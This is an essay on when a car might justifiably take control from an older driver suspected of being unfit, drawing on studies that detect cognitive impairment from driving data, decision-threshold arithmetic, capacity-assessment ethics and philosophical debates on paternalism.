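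The result depends heavily on who takes the test. Suppose doctors gave it only to patients they were already worried about, and 30% of those were unfit. Out of 1,000 such patients, the test would flag 270 unfit drivers and 70 fit ones, so 79% of the flagged drivers would be unfit. This is a strong argument for New Zealand's policy of testing people only when there is a reason to.

A second test also helps. If the 140 flagged drivers in the table took a road test that was right 90% of the time, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first test, about four in five of those who failed both would be unfit. But four or five more unfit drivers would pass the road test and keep driving. If both tests tended to fail the same fit drivers, such as those who get nervous when assessed, the second would help much less.

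### Detecting impairment from everyday driving

A car can collect data on someone's driving without a test. In the DRIVES Project at Washington University in St. Louis, volunteers drive with a recorder in their car and have their cognition assessed every year. *Early Detours* (Chen, Carr and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40 months of driving by 321 people aged 65 and over, 56 of whom had mild cognitive impairment (MCI).

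The two groups drove in much the same way at first. Over time, those with MCI reduced their driving faster. They made fewer and shorter trips, drove less in the daytime, stayed closer to home and went to a narrower range of places. They also had fewer speeding events, but slightly more hard cornering.

Using driving data alone, Chen and colleagues could distinguish the groups with an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.89). If you picked one driver with MCI and one without at random, the model would give the driver with MCI the higher risk score 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers added demographic details, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease and cognitive test scores, the AUC rose only to 0.86. That gain may be partly circular, because cognitive testing had helped to determine who had MCI.

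An AUC of 0.82 is well short of the accuracy assumed in the table. If the scores of drivers with and without MCI follow bell curves of the same width, a model with that AUC could classify about 74% of each group correctly. In a population of 1,000 drivers, 50 of them with MCI, it would flag 37 with MCI and 246 without it. Only 13% of the flagged drivers would have MCI, and many of those with MCI might still be fit to drive.

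### F1 scores and data leakage

Earlier models seem more accurate. Their developers reported an *F1 score*, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged people who have the condition) and *recall* (the share of people with the condition whom the model flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect model has an F1 score of 1, and a model with low precision or low recall has a low score. The test in the table has a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.90, so its F1 is 0.47. If half of the 1,000 drivers had been unfit, the same test's precision and F1 would both have been 0.90. An F1 score therefore means little unless you know how common the condition was among the people in the study.

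*LiveDrive AI* (Al-Hindawi, Serhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these earlier models. Di and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.88 with driving and demographic data from 2,977 people. Bayat and colleagues used location data to predict *preclinical* Alzheimer's disease, the stage before symptoms appear. Their F1 was 0.82 with driving data alone and 0.88 when they added age.

The 2,977 drivers came from LongROAD, an American study of older drivers, and Tappen and colleagues report that only 64 had MCI or dementia. If precision and recall were both 0.88 across those drivers, the model would have found 56 of the 64 and wrongly flagged only about eight of the other 2,913. It is hard to believe that trip lengths and braking could reveal so much. Age was also the strongest predictor, so the model's success doesn't show that driving data would help much in telling which of two 82-year-olds had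 MCI or dementia.

Al-Hindawi and colleagues suspect *data leakage*, in which information from the test data gets into the training data. The earlier researchers treated each month of driving as a separate case, so one month of a woman's driving could help train the model while another month helped test it. The model could learn her habits, such as a weekly trip to her sister, and use them to classify the second month correctly without detecting any impairment. It would do much worse with drivers who were not in the training data.

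To prevent this, Al-Hindawi and colleagues kept all of each driver's data on one side of the split. In their 2025 pilot, 21 people drove laps of a 540-metre circuit. Al-Hindawi, Wu and colleagues then moved to ordinary roads in *Leveraging Naturalistic Driving Digital Biomarkers for Early Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2026). They recruited 22 people, eight with MCI, and recorded most of them for about a week in their own cars. Three withdrew.

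The best model in the 2026 study had an accuracy of 78% and an AUC of 0.77. Unimpaired drivers made about 79% of the recorded trips, so a program that labelled every trip as unimpaired would have been about as accurate. The AUC is better evidence that the model detected something, but only seven impaired drivers were left in the study, so one unusual person could change the result.

People with mild cognitive impairment have good days and bad days, so Al-Hindawi and colleagues suggest scoring each driver by the share of trips that look impaired. They would use a high score to refer the driver for further evaluation, not to diagnose.

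Tappen and colleagues studied 4,739 trips by 36 people. Three had mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and ten had "pre-MCI", meaning that either their test results or their clinical rating was abnormal, but not both. The impaired group took shorter trips, ran their engines at higher speeds and pressed the accelerator less steadily. The unimpaired group drove faster, and they braked hard and turned sharply more often.

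In this group, software that treated hard braking as a sign of decline would have tended to flag the healthier drivers. A hard stop could mean that a driver with quick reactions saw a child run into the road.

### Predicting a diagnosis is not predicting a crash

Most of these models predict whether a clinician would diagnose someone with MCI or Alzheimer's disease, not whether that person will crash. Someone can have such a diagnosis and still be safe to drive. Tappen and colleagues cite an Australian study in which drivers with MCI had some extra trouble with intersections, roundabouts, parking and finding their way, but the investigators did not think these problems justified restrictions.

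The drivers with MCI in the DRIVES Project stood out largely because they drove less, which makes a crash less likely in any given year. Someone may also drive less because of a bad hip, a husband's death or a new grocery delivery service. If the woman's car locked itself because she had stopped driving at night and kept to familiar streets, it would take control from her for changes that a doctor might recommend.

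One practical reason researchers predict diagnoses rather than crashes is that crashes are rare. Based on the AAA Foundation's figures, a driver aged 80 or over who drives 5,000 miles a year would have a police-reported crash about once every 46 years. At that rate, the 321 drivers in the DRIVES Project would have had about 23 crashes in 40 months, and the 56 with MCI would have had about four. Four crashes are too few to train a reliable model. A carmaker with recordings from hundreds of thousands of cars could do much better if it could link them to crash records and tell who was driving.

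Road-test results are more practical to predict in a small study. Putra and colleagues trained a model to identify the worst 15% of their 94 drivers, with an AUC of 0.85. But the model used brain scans, which a car can't take, and more than a quarter of the drivers it flagged were not among the worst. The researchers also chose the 15% cut-off partly because their models performed best there, which probably makes the result look better than it would in a new group.

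Detecting drunk drivers is easier to validate than judging fitness to drive, because a blood or breath test can show within minutes whether a driver was drunk, and no such test exists for fitness.

### General Motors' "driver retirement score"

General Motors (GM) has applied for a patent on a system that would score driving directly. The system would combine information people report with data from sensors in the car. The US patent office published the application on 28 August 2025, according to De Maris and De Maris in *GM technology aims to identify older motorists no longer fit to drive*.

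The Autopian's *GM Patents A System That Will Tell You When You Need To* lists the system's inputs, some reported and others measured by sensors. The reported inputs include medical conditions, complaints about the person's driving, physical ability and the driver's own confidence. The sensors would track reaction time, following distance, lane drifting, turn signal use, speeding, wrong turns, fatigue and squinting, among other things. The system would also count how often other drivers honk, which might penalise someone for living in a busy city. Machine-learning software could vary the weight of each input.

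The software would turn all this into a score and rate the driver as "acceptable", "questionable" or "unacceptable". It could also track whether the driver was improving or getting worse. According to Jalopnik's *New GM Patent Could Get Old, Dangerous Drivers Off The Road*, the system would send the driver a report with recommendations and notify a designated contact. De Maris and De Maris ask whether insurers or government agencies might see the score too.

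According to The Autopian, GM's application does not mention disabling the car, so GM is describing a system that advises people rather than one that stops them from driving. GM may never build it, since carmakers routinely patent technology they never use, according to Kelley Blue Book's *GM Patents Tech to Tell Older Drivers When to Give Up Keys*.

GM's approach is in one respect better than predicting a diagnosis, because lane drifting and slow reactions are more obviously connected to safety than how often someone goes out. But several of the reported inputs depend on the driver's honesty. To show that the score works, GM would have to demonstrate that drivers rated "unacceptable" fail road tests or crash more often than those rated "acceptable", including among people of the same age. A patent application doesn't have to contain that evidence. Until somebody produces it, a bad score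 would be a good reason for the woman to take a road test, but not for her car to lock.

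## How sure must a system be before it takes control?

How sure a system must be before it takes control depends on how much harm it would do by taking over from someone fit, and how much by leaving someone unfit in control. Doctors often treat people who probably don't have a disease, if the disease is deadly and the treatment is mild. In the same way, a car could be right to take control from the flagged driver in the earlier example, even though she had a 32% chance of being unfit.

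### A threshold for revocation

Let p be the chance that a driver is unfit. Let B be the net benefit of revoking an unfit driver's control, and C the net harm of revoking a fit driver's. If the car locks, it has a chance p of doing B worth of good and a chance 1 − p of doing C worth of harm. Compared with doing nothing, the average result is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

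p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is four times C, the threshold is C ÷ 5C, or 20%, so the car should lock out a driver whose p is 32%. The average gain is 0.32 × 4C − 0.68 × C, or 0.60C. If B equals C, the threshold is 50%, and locking out the same driver causes an average loss of 0.36C. The average gain is zero when B is about 2.1 times C, so a designer who can't put an exact value on B or C could still ask whether B is clearly more than twice C.

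Medicine has used this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer and gives it in the equivalent form 1 ÷ (1 + B/C).

B and C are each the difference between two outcomes. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example that assigns 95 points of harm to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated one, 5 to an unneeded intervention, and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. Intervening therefore spares a sick person 80 points (B) and adds 5 points for a healthy person (C), so the threshold is 5 ÷ (80 + 5), or about 6%.

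The same calculation works for driving, here with invented numbers. Suppose losing the car does any driver, fit or unfit, 20 points of harm in missed outings, lost company and lost control. An unfit driver causes an average of 100 points of harm in crashes, and a fit one causes almost none. The net benefit of stopping an unfit driver, B, is therefore 100 − 20 = 80 points. The harm of stopping a fit one, C, is 20 points, so the threshold is again 20%.

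On these assumptions, the threshold is the loss from being stopped divided by the harm an unfit driver would do (20 ÷ 100, or 20%). If an unfit driver would do only 40 points of harm, the threshold would be 50%. If she would do less than 20, the car should never lock her out, even if it were certain that she was unfit, because losing the car would do more harm than her driving.

Anything that makes the loss smaller lowers the threshold. A car that took over the steering but still drove the woman to her sister's house might reduce her loss from 20 points to 5, and could then act at 5%. Two seconds of unnecessary braking usually does very little harm compared with a crash, so a car can brake on much weaker evidence than it would need to lock the engine.

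### Adding a restriction

A car doesn't have to choose between locking and doing nothing. Suppose a restriction, such as a ban on driving at night, keeps 70% of the benefit of revocation at 30% of the harm. Its average result is

0.7pB − 0.3(1 − p)C

With B four times C, the restriction is better than doing nothing when 2.8p is larger than 0.3(1 − p), which means p is above 0.3 ÷ 3.1, or about 10%. Full revocation adds the remaining 30% of the benefit (1.2p) and the remaining 70% of the harm, 0.7(1 − p). The extra benefit exceeds the extra harm only when p is above 0.7 ÷ 1.9, or about 37%. The restriction is therefore the best of the three choices when p is between about 10% and 37%, which includes the driver at 32%.

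| Response to a driver with p = 32% | Average result if B = 4C | Average result if B = C |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Restriction | 0.69C | 0.02C |
| Revocation | 0.60C | −0.36C |

For this driver, the restriction is the best option when B is between about 0.9 and 5 times C. This wide range makes restrictions attractive to a designer who doesn't know the true ratio of B to C.

This result holds only if the restriction prevents a larger share of the danger than of the driving she values. If it halved both the benefit and the harm, both cut-offs would move to 20% and it would never be the single best choice. A night-time ban does well only if the woman is much more dangerous at night and has little reason to go out then.

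### Finding out more before acting

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of running a test and derived two thresholds. Below the lower one, a doctor should withhold treatment, and above the upper one she should treat straight away. Between the two, she should test and use the result to decide.

For the flagged driver, the test could be the road test from the earlier example, which is right 90% of the time. If the car locks only when she fails it, and B is four times C, the average result is 0.9 × 0.32 × 4C − 0.1 × 0.68 × C, or 1.08C. Suppose the fee, stress and delay together amount to a tenth of C. The average result is then 0.98C, still well above that of the restriction or the lock. Under the same assumptions, the road test is the best choice for any driver with a p between about 5% and 62%.

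Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the standard model recommends testing too rarely because it treats every result as a pass or fail. Many tests produce a score, and the best pass mark depends on how likely the problem was before the test. An examiner who scored the woman's drive could set a stricter pass mark for her than for a driver the car had not flagged.

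*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an email assistant that estimated the chance that a user wanted to schedule a meeting. It opened the calendar if the estimate was above one threshold, did nothing if it was below another, and asked the user if it was in between. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, calls these options "act, ask, or wait". Users could set the thresholds. When software is unsure, Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly, which is also an argument for restricting a person's control rather than taking all of it.

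LookOut's mistakes delayed its users by a few seconds, and the user always knew the right answer to its question. A driver who feels sure she is safe may be wrong, so asking her would give a car much less information than a road test would.

### Should a riskier choice require more ability?

Bioethicists have argued since the 1980s about the similar question of whether a patient needs more ability to make a dangerous decision than to make a safe one. Those who think so favour a *sliding scale*, on which the standard for decision-making capacity rises with the risk.

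James Drane proposed a three-level scale for judging patients' competence, which Culver and Gert (1990) describe and criticise in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*. A patient who accepts a safe, effective treatment only has to be aware of her situation and agree to it. If the diagnosis is doubtful or there are several reasonable options, she has to understand their risks and base her decision on them. If her choice is life-threatening and seems irrational to both doctors and the public, she also has to give reasons that connect the medical facts with her own values. The reasons don't have to be scientific, as long as they aren't purely private.

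Buchanan and Brock (1986), in *Deciding for Others*, defended a similar view, in which the standard depends on the expected harm or benefit of the patient's choice. English judges also adopted it, and one wrote in 1992, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." The view is attractive because it protects people's freedom when little is at stake and their safety when a lot is. *Neuroethics and treatment without consent*, a recent paper, still endorses this view.

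Kim and Berens (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, defend the sliding scale by comparing its errors with those of a fixed standard. A fixed standard has to ignore risk, so they place it in the middle of the range where assessors are unsure. The sliding scale sets a lower standard for safe decisions and a higher one for dangerous decisions. Because safe decisions are much more common, the fixed standard wrongly finds a larger number of capable people incapable. The sliding scale more often lets incapable people decide.

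Suppose capable people make 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are low-risk. A fixed standard that wrongly finds them incapable 10% of the time makes 100 errors. A sliding scale might wrongly find them incapable for 4% of the low-risk decisions and 30% of the high-risk ones, making 66 errors (36 + 30). This lower total answers the charge that the sliding scale is simply a way for doctors to overrule more people. But the sliding scale wrongly overrules 30 of the high-risk decisions, while the fixed standard overrules 10, so its advantage is smaller if errors are weighted by their seriousness.

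The same argument applies well to a car that judges each journey separately. Most of the woman's trips are short and low-risk, so the car could let her drive to the shops and intervene only before she joined a motorway.

### Able to accept but not to refuse

The best-known objection to the sliding scale is that it could give a person the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, imagines Joe, who needs a safe operation that could save his life. Accepting it is low-risk and refusing it is high-risk, so Joe might meet the scale's standard for accepting but not for refusing.

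Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that this makes little sense, because Joe has to understand and compare having the operation and not having it, whichever he chooses. Buchanan and Brock saw and accepted that a person could have the capacity to make one choice but not the other. Culver and Gert reply that this defeats the purpose of assessing capacity, which is to find out who may decide either way.

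Culver and Gert describe a severely depressed man who understands his illness and the treatment but refuses food, fluids and electroconvulsive therapy because he wants to die. Suppose his mood lifts slightly and he agrees to treatment, but then it drops again and he refuses. His doctors would accept his consent but overrule his refusal, although his understanding had not changed. Like Fogal and Schwan, Culver and Gert would let the doctors overrule him but not call him incompetent. They think the real reason for overruling him is that he would die for no good reason.

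Whether someone is judged to have the capacity to make a choice can depend on how dangerous the choice seems. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and a swallowing problem. One assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Nothing in the account suggests that her thinking had improved in the meantime.

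Defenders of the sliding scale point to skills for which competence depends on risk. The philosopher Ian Wilks gives the example of a moderately reliable acrobat who is competent to walk a tightrope with a net below but not without one. Pugh reports that Pickering and colleagues (2022) think such examples assume what they are meant to prove, by building safety into the idea of capacity. He adds that walking a tightrope competently means not getting hurt, whereas people can make a decision competently and still come to harm.

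For the woman in the car, fitness to drive is like walking a tightrope, because it means being able to drive safely. A sliding standard suits it, since she can be fit for quiet streets and unfit for a motorway at night. Her capacity to decide whether to stop driving is more like Joe's, because she needs the same ability to weigh the case for stopping whether she says yes or no.

Drane's levels also fit her decision badly. Under them, she could give up driving with hardly any questions but would have to justify carrying on. That treats stopping as the safe choice, although people who stop driving risk depression and isolation. The lawyer Elyn Saks raised this difficulty in 1991 when she asked, "who is to define harm?" Assessors will set a high standard for driving if they think mainly of crashes, or for giving it up if they think mainly of loneliness.

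Culver and Gert's test would rarely support locking the car for her sake alone. They would overrule a competent person only to prevent death or serious permanent injury that she has no adequate reason to risk. Many sensible people would accept seeing her sister as a reason to take some risk on the road.

### Better evidence instead of a higher standard

Several critics of the sliding scale still think that risk should affect how assessors work. In *Risk and Capacity*, Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2023) separate three things that could increase with the risk: the ability a person needs, the evidence an assessor needs before reaching a finding, and the effort put into the assessment. Drane's scale raises the required ability, while DeMarco (2002) keeps it fixed and asks for clearer evidence that the patient has it when more is at stake.

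Pugh also keeps the standard fixed, but he wants assessors to gather more evidence. His example is Elliot, an older man who breaks his leg and then refuses to return to his care home. Nurses worry that he is depressed and confused. They could consult a specialist in old-age psychiatry, ask his daughter whether his wishes have changed, and give him formal tests. The specialist might find that he isn't depressed, or his daughter might report that his refusal contradicts everything he said before. Better evidence can prevent both kinds of error, whereas moving the standard reduces one kind but increases the other.

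DeMarco's proposal has some of the same drawback. If drivers like the woman had to give clearer proof of their fitness but had no better way to prove it, the car would lock out more people who are fit to drive. The stricter requirement would help most if drivers also got a better way to meet it.

Thomas Douglas gives a different reason for treating refusals more strictly. He accepts that Joe needs the same mental capacity to consent to the operation as to refuse it, but thinks a doctor should require stronger evidence of that capacity when Joe refuses, because wrongly accepting a refusal could kill him. Pugh replies that wrongly overruling Joe is also worse when more is at stake, since doctors would be operating on a man who had validly refused.

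The threshold rule helps settle this disagreement. If B and C both grow tenfold, C ÷ (B + C) doesn't change, so a driver at 32% stays on the same side of the threshold. But the road test becomes ten times as valuable and costs no more than before. So if Pugh is right that both harms grow together, the system should seek better evidence and keep the same threshold. If only the harm of missing an unfit driver grows, as when she starts driving a minibus instead of a small car, the threshold should fall, as Douglas's argument implies.

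Pugh acknowledges that thorough assessments have drawbacks. They take staff time, can distress people, and may undermine their trust in their own judgment, so he would reserve them for serious decisions. A car that required its driver to take a road test after every clumsy turn would cause similar problems.

English law is now close to Pugh's view. In a 2008 child protection case, the House of Lords ruled that civil courts have a single standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. Shipsides and colleagues conclude that a court can't require more or less evidence of incapacity because a decision is dangerous. In the threshold rule, the law sets p at 50%, as if the two errors were equally bad. If the woman's 32% were the chance that she lacked capacity, a court would have to find that she had it.

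Courts expect more effort to assess a person's capacity when lives are at risk. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), a man with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment, and his doctors took his refusals at face value. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to life because nobody had properly examined whether he could make the decision. Shipsides and colleagues also note that carers acting outside court need only a reasonable belief that someone lacks capacity. Weaker grounds are enough in an emergency when there is no time to investigate.

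For the driver at 32%, gathering more evidence is the most convincing of these approaches. Her case can wait for a road test, and a restriction could reduce the danger in the meantime.

### Limits of the rule

The accuracy of this calculation depends on the values used for B and C, which nobody has measured. After the Ontario warnings, depression visits rose by more than crash visits fell, so it is far from obvious that B is four times C. But those figures combine fit and unfit patients, while B concerns only the unfit and C only the fit.

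People also value the same outcomes differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add to the formula a weight for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. In the driving example, if the woman minds losing her car twice as much as the designer assumed, the loss counts as 40 points, the threshold rises to 40%, and the car should not lock. It is less clear whether her weighting should decide when other people share the risk.

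The same researchers warn against counting an outcome twice. If p is the chance that the woman would fail a road test, B has to allow for the fact that most unfit drivers don't crash in a given year. But if p is the chance that she will crash, p already includes that allowance, and repeating it in B would understate the danger. A designer who switches between these two meanings of "unfit" can get almost any threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that doctors have not used the original model widely, partly because its thresholds can look implausibly far from what doctors actually do.

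Errors also build up over time. Suppose the car reassesses the woman on every trip and wrongly locks out a fit driver once in 1,000 trips. If she is fit to drive, makes 600 trips a year, and the errors are independent, she has a 45% chance of being wrongly locked out at least once within a year and a 95% chance within five. To keep the five-year figure down to 5%, the car could wrongly lock her out no more than about once in 58,000 trips. Scoring her on all her trips together, as Al-Hindawi and colleagues suggest, would help, but for the rule to work, the score must also be *calibrated*, meaning that about 32 of every 100 drivers it rates at 32% really are unfit.

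The rule adds up benefits and harms without regard to who bears them. Suppose software wrongly flags 8% of fit drivers in general but 30% of fit drivers with Parkinson's disease, because a tremor resembles poor steering. Few drivers have Parkinson's, so the total hardly changes and the system can still satisfy the rule. Pugh mentions that a wrong finding of incapacity can do serious harm to women who refuse medical interventions in childbirth. A designer should therefore check the rate of false revocations in each group as well as overall.

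Even perfectly accurate estimates could lead to unequal treatment. A woman in a village without a bus loses more when her car locks than a woman in a city with cheap taxis. If their losses are 40 and 10 points and an unfit driver does 100 points of harm, the car should lock when the chance that the driver is unfit exceeds 40% in the village and 10% in the city. If both women have a 32% chance of being unfit, the car should lock for the city driver but not for the villager. This follows from counting their losses, but the city driver could fairly ask why she has to meet a stricter standard. Better transport in the village would remove much of the difference between their thresholds.

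Some people reject this weighing altogether. For Pugh, a basic commitment of medical ethics is that respecting someone's autonomous choice takes priority over protecting her interests. If that priority were absolute, no benefit to the woman herself could justify overruling her autonomous choice. The rule can represent such a priority only by making C so large that the threshold approaches 100%.

A weaker version of this view is easier to apply and has a good deal in its favour. A designer could refuse to impose any lasting revocation unless the driver is more likely unfit than not, whatever the values of B and C. Without that rule, if B were 99 times C, the threshold would be 1%, and the car should lock out a driver with a 98% chance of being fit. The calculation might favour this, but the car would take a lasting freedom from 49 fit people to stop one unfit one. The rule would, however,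 leave some unfit drivers on the road because their estimated chance of being unfit was below 50%. The woman might reasonably accept that risk for herself, but a cyclist in her path has not agreed to it.

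## Does it matter whether the danger is to the person or to others?

John Stuart Mill's *harm principle*, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that people may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* (Wilkinson, 2023) picks out two of Mill's arguments: people develop by making their own choices, and anyone who overrules them may be mistaken about what is good for them.

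The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because you believe it will make them better off. By this definition, a designer who programs the woman's car to lock is being paternalistic if they do it only to protect her, but not if they do it to protect cyclists, even though she can't drive in either case.

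Mill allowed a bystander to seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is possible but not certain, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or otherwise unable to think clearly. Automatic braking for a wall that the driver hasn't seen is very similar to seizing the man. Locking her engine is different because the risk on any one trip is small and there is time to warn her. But if dementia prevents her from thinking about the warning, Mill's exception for people who can't think clearly may apply to her.

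### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this exception in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Soft paternalism* protects people from choices that are not truly their own, while *hard paternalism* overrules a competent adult's voluntary choice. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism as a reason for criminal laws and rejected hard paternalism. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* lists factors that can make a choice less than fully voluntary, including coercion, factual mistakes, poor reasoning and strong emotion.

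Few choices are free of all these faults, so Feinberg required only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and he set a higher standard when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse. An assessor who disliked a dangerous choice could use this variable standard, like the sliding scale for capacity, to overrule the choice and describe hard paternalism as soft.

Suppose two women drift out of their lanes equally often. One is sure she never drifts, because she forgets the car's warnings. The other has watched the recordings and would rather risk death than see less of her sister. If the car locks to protect them, that is soft paternalism toward the first woman and hard paternalism toward the second, but the car could not distinguish the two cases from its steering data.

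Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), defends hard paternalism, arguing that people reason much worse than they think. She imagines a man about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. If she told him and he didn't believe her, she would grab his arm. She thinks many everyday choices are similar. Most smokers wish they had never started, but about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite health campaigns and high prices, so she would ban cigarettes. She sees no clear line between informed and uninformed choices, because people often only half grasp a danger they have heard about. Her only test is whether stopping someone does more good than harm, counting the psychological burden of being stopped as a harm.

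A soft paternalist would also grab the man's arm, since he is wrong about what is in the glass. The example supports locking out the driver who forgets her warnings, but not the one who has watched the recordings. Conly could answer that the second woman doesn't vividly imagine what a crash would be like. That may be true, but if accepting a serious risk were proof of faulty thinking, nobody could knowingly accept one. Even a paternalist who wants only to serve the woman's own goals has to weigh her safety against her sister, and may do so differently than she would.

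Conly also defends laws passed by an elected government, and she doesn't want individuals to interfere in one another's lives as they see fit, so her argument would not entitle a carmaker to decide by itself who may drive.

Arneson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on people's poor reasoning. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts and a religious government that dictates almost every important choice are both paternalistic, but the seat belt law takes away very little of anyone's control over their life. He thinks it is fanatical to rule out a slight interference when the good at stake is enormous. This is a convincing defence of two seconds of automatic braking, even for a driver who would rather not have it, but a much weaker one of a lasting revocation of control, which can change how someone spends most of her week.

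### Who is hurt when older drivers crash

Almost any unsafe driver endangers both herself and others, so it matters how the harm is divided between them. In the United States, the older drivers themselves accounted for 57% of deaths in crashes involving drivers aged 70 and over in 2024, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Older people* (2026). In Great Britain, about half of the people killed or seriously injured in crashes involving older drivers that year were outside the older driver's car, according to the government factsheet *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025).

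| Crashes involving | Drivers of that age | Their passengers | People outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| US driver under 30 (deaths) | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| US driver aged 30–69 (deaths) | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| US driver aged 70 or over (deaths) | 57% | 13% | 30% |
| British driver over 70 (deaths and serious injuries) | 37% | 13% | 49% |
| Other British drivers (deaths and serious injuries) | 33% | 16% | 51% |

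The gap between the two countries comes partly from what they count. Older drivers are frail, so counting only deaths makes them a larger share of the casualties. Of the 239 people who died in the British crashes, 115 (48%) were the older drivers. That is still below the American figure, so the countries must differ in other ways too.

Frailty also lowers the American share of deaths outside the car, which can make the danger to other people seem smaller than it is. Per mile driven, drivers aged 80 and over died at more than six times the rate of drivers aged 30 to 49, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. If older drivers were less frail, fewer of them would die but they would kill just as many other people, so those people would make up a larger share of the deaths.

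The American crashes killed 1,582 people outside the older drivers' cars, or about one for every 23,000 licence holders aged 70 and over. The older drivers were not to blame for all of those crashes. *Revisiting Older Drivers' Risks of At-fault Motor Vehicle Collisions in Japan* looked only at collisions the drivers had caused. It found that older drivers hit cyclists and pedestrians more often than other drivers, but the number of people injured per collision was not much higher.

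Whether a car should lock can depend on how much of the harm falls on other people. In the earlier invented example, an unfit driver caused 100 points of harm and losing the car caused her 20, so the threshold for locking was 20%. If 30 of the 100 points fell on people outside the car, and the designer left the rest of the risk to her judgment, the threshold would rise to 67% (20 ÷ 30). With 49 points, it would be 41%. At either threshold, the car should no longer lock out the driver with a 32% chance of being unfit. The 30% and 49% shares describe older drivers in general, though, and could differ for unfit ones.

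Passengers don't fit neatly into the distinction between danger to the driver and danger to others. Cox notes that older drivers' passengers are usually older too. A husband who knows that his wife drifts out of her lane can accept the risk when he gets in, but a grandchild in the back seat can't, and neither can a friend who doesn't know that the car has flagged her driving.

The harm principle also doesn't settle how much danger to others is too much, since even the best drivers cause some. The oldest drivers kill fewer other people per mile than drivers under 30 do. If a state accepts the risk from a typical 25-year-old man, it can hardly stop an 82-year-old woman for posing the same risk. It needs evidence that she is more dangerous than drivers it allows on the road.

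Her alternatives also matter. The North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that people could have a duty to use self-driving cars if the cars greatly reduced serious risks to others who had not accepted those risks, no considerably better option existed and the burden was not excessive. If a self-driving car could safely take the woman to her sister's house, she would have less reason to put a cyclist at risk by driving herself.

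### A rule for overruling a machine

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, apply a similar distinction to machines that refuse orders. They propose that a machine should always give its reasons for refusing. The user may overrule the refusal if the danger is to the user, but not if it is to the surroundings, including other people, because a nearby worker can't consent to the risk as the operator can. Users could also overrule a refusal made on legal or ethical grounds, as when a passenger needs a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. Anyone who overrules the machine must show that they have the authority to do so, and must accept liability for what follows.

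The proposal, a short position paper, isn't fully consistent. Slavkovik and colleagues also write that the user should have no choice when obeying their command would cause direct, serious harm to "the user or someone else". One of their examples is a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go just as a driver runs a red light. But under their main rule, the owner could overrule the dog, because she is the one in danger.

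Mill's bridge example suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. The owner doesn't know about the car and doesn't want it to hit her, so the robot should hold her back and tell her why. Once she knows, the case for letting her decide is much stronger.

It can also be unclear whom an order endangers. Slavkovik and colleagues illustrate danger to the user with a medical robot that refuses a surgeon's risky plan. But the surgeon is the user, and the risk falls on the patient, so the patient would have to consent, not just the surgeon.

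Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could refuse to let a person drive at night after too many accidents under human control. Driving at night endangers both the driver and others, so it is unclear how to apply a rule that lets people override a system when the danger is to themselves but not when it is to others. If any danger to others rules out an override, a driver could almost never overrule her car, but if danger to herself is enough to allow one, other people lose their protection. The rule therefore needs a minimum level of danger to others, below which the driver decides.

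A rule that lets a driver overrule the car by accepting liability also needs a check on whether she understands the danger, because a driver who forgets every warning could still press a button to accept liability. To meet Feinberg's standard as well, the rule would have to let her overrule the car only if her choice was voluntary enough.

### An empty road, a school and a kerb

Suppose a frail man of 85 is driving alone on an empty country road. His reactions are slow, and a crash at 40 miles an hour would probably kill him. His car warns him and starts to pull over. Under Slavkovik and colleagues' rule he may overrule it, and if he understands the risk, that seems right. But the road may not stay empty. The car can't detect what is round the next bend, and it would be dangerous to take the steering from him suddenly when a tractor appears. It would be safer to agree a limit in advance,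 such as the edge of the next village.

The same man then approaches a school as the children are leaving. They haven't accepted any risk from his driving, so he isn't entitled to overrule the car. The car could protect them without ending his journey by slowing down, steering him past the school, or choosing another route. Designing only for schools would miss most of the people at risk. In Britain, people aged 16 and under made up about 5% of those killed or seriously injured in collisions involving older drivers between 2020 and 2024.

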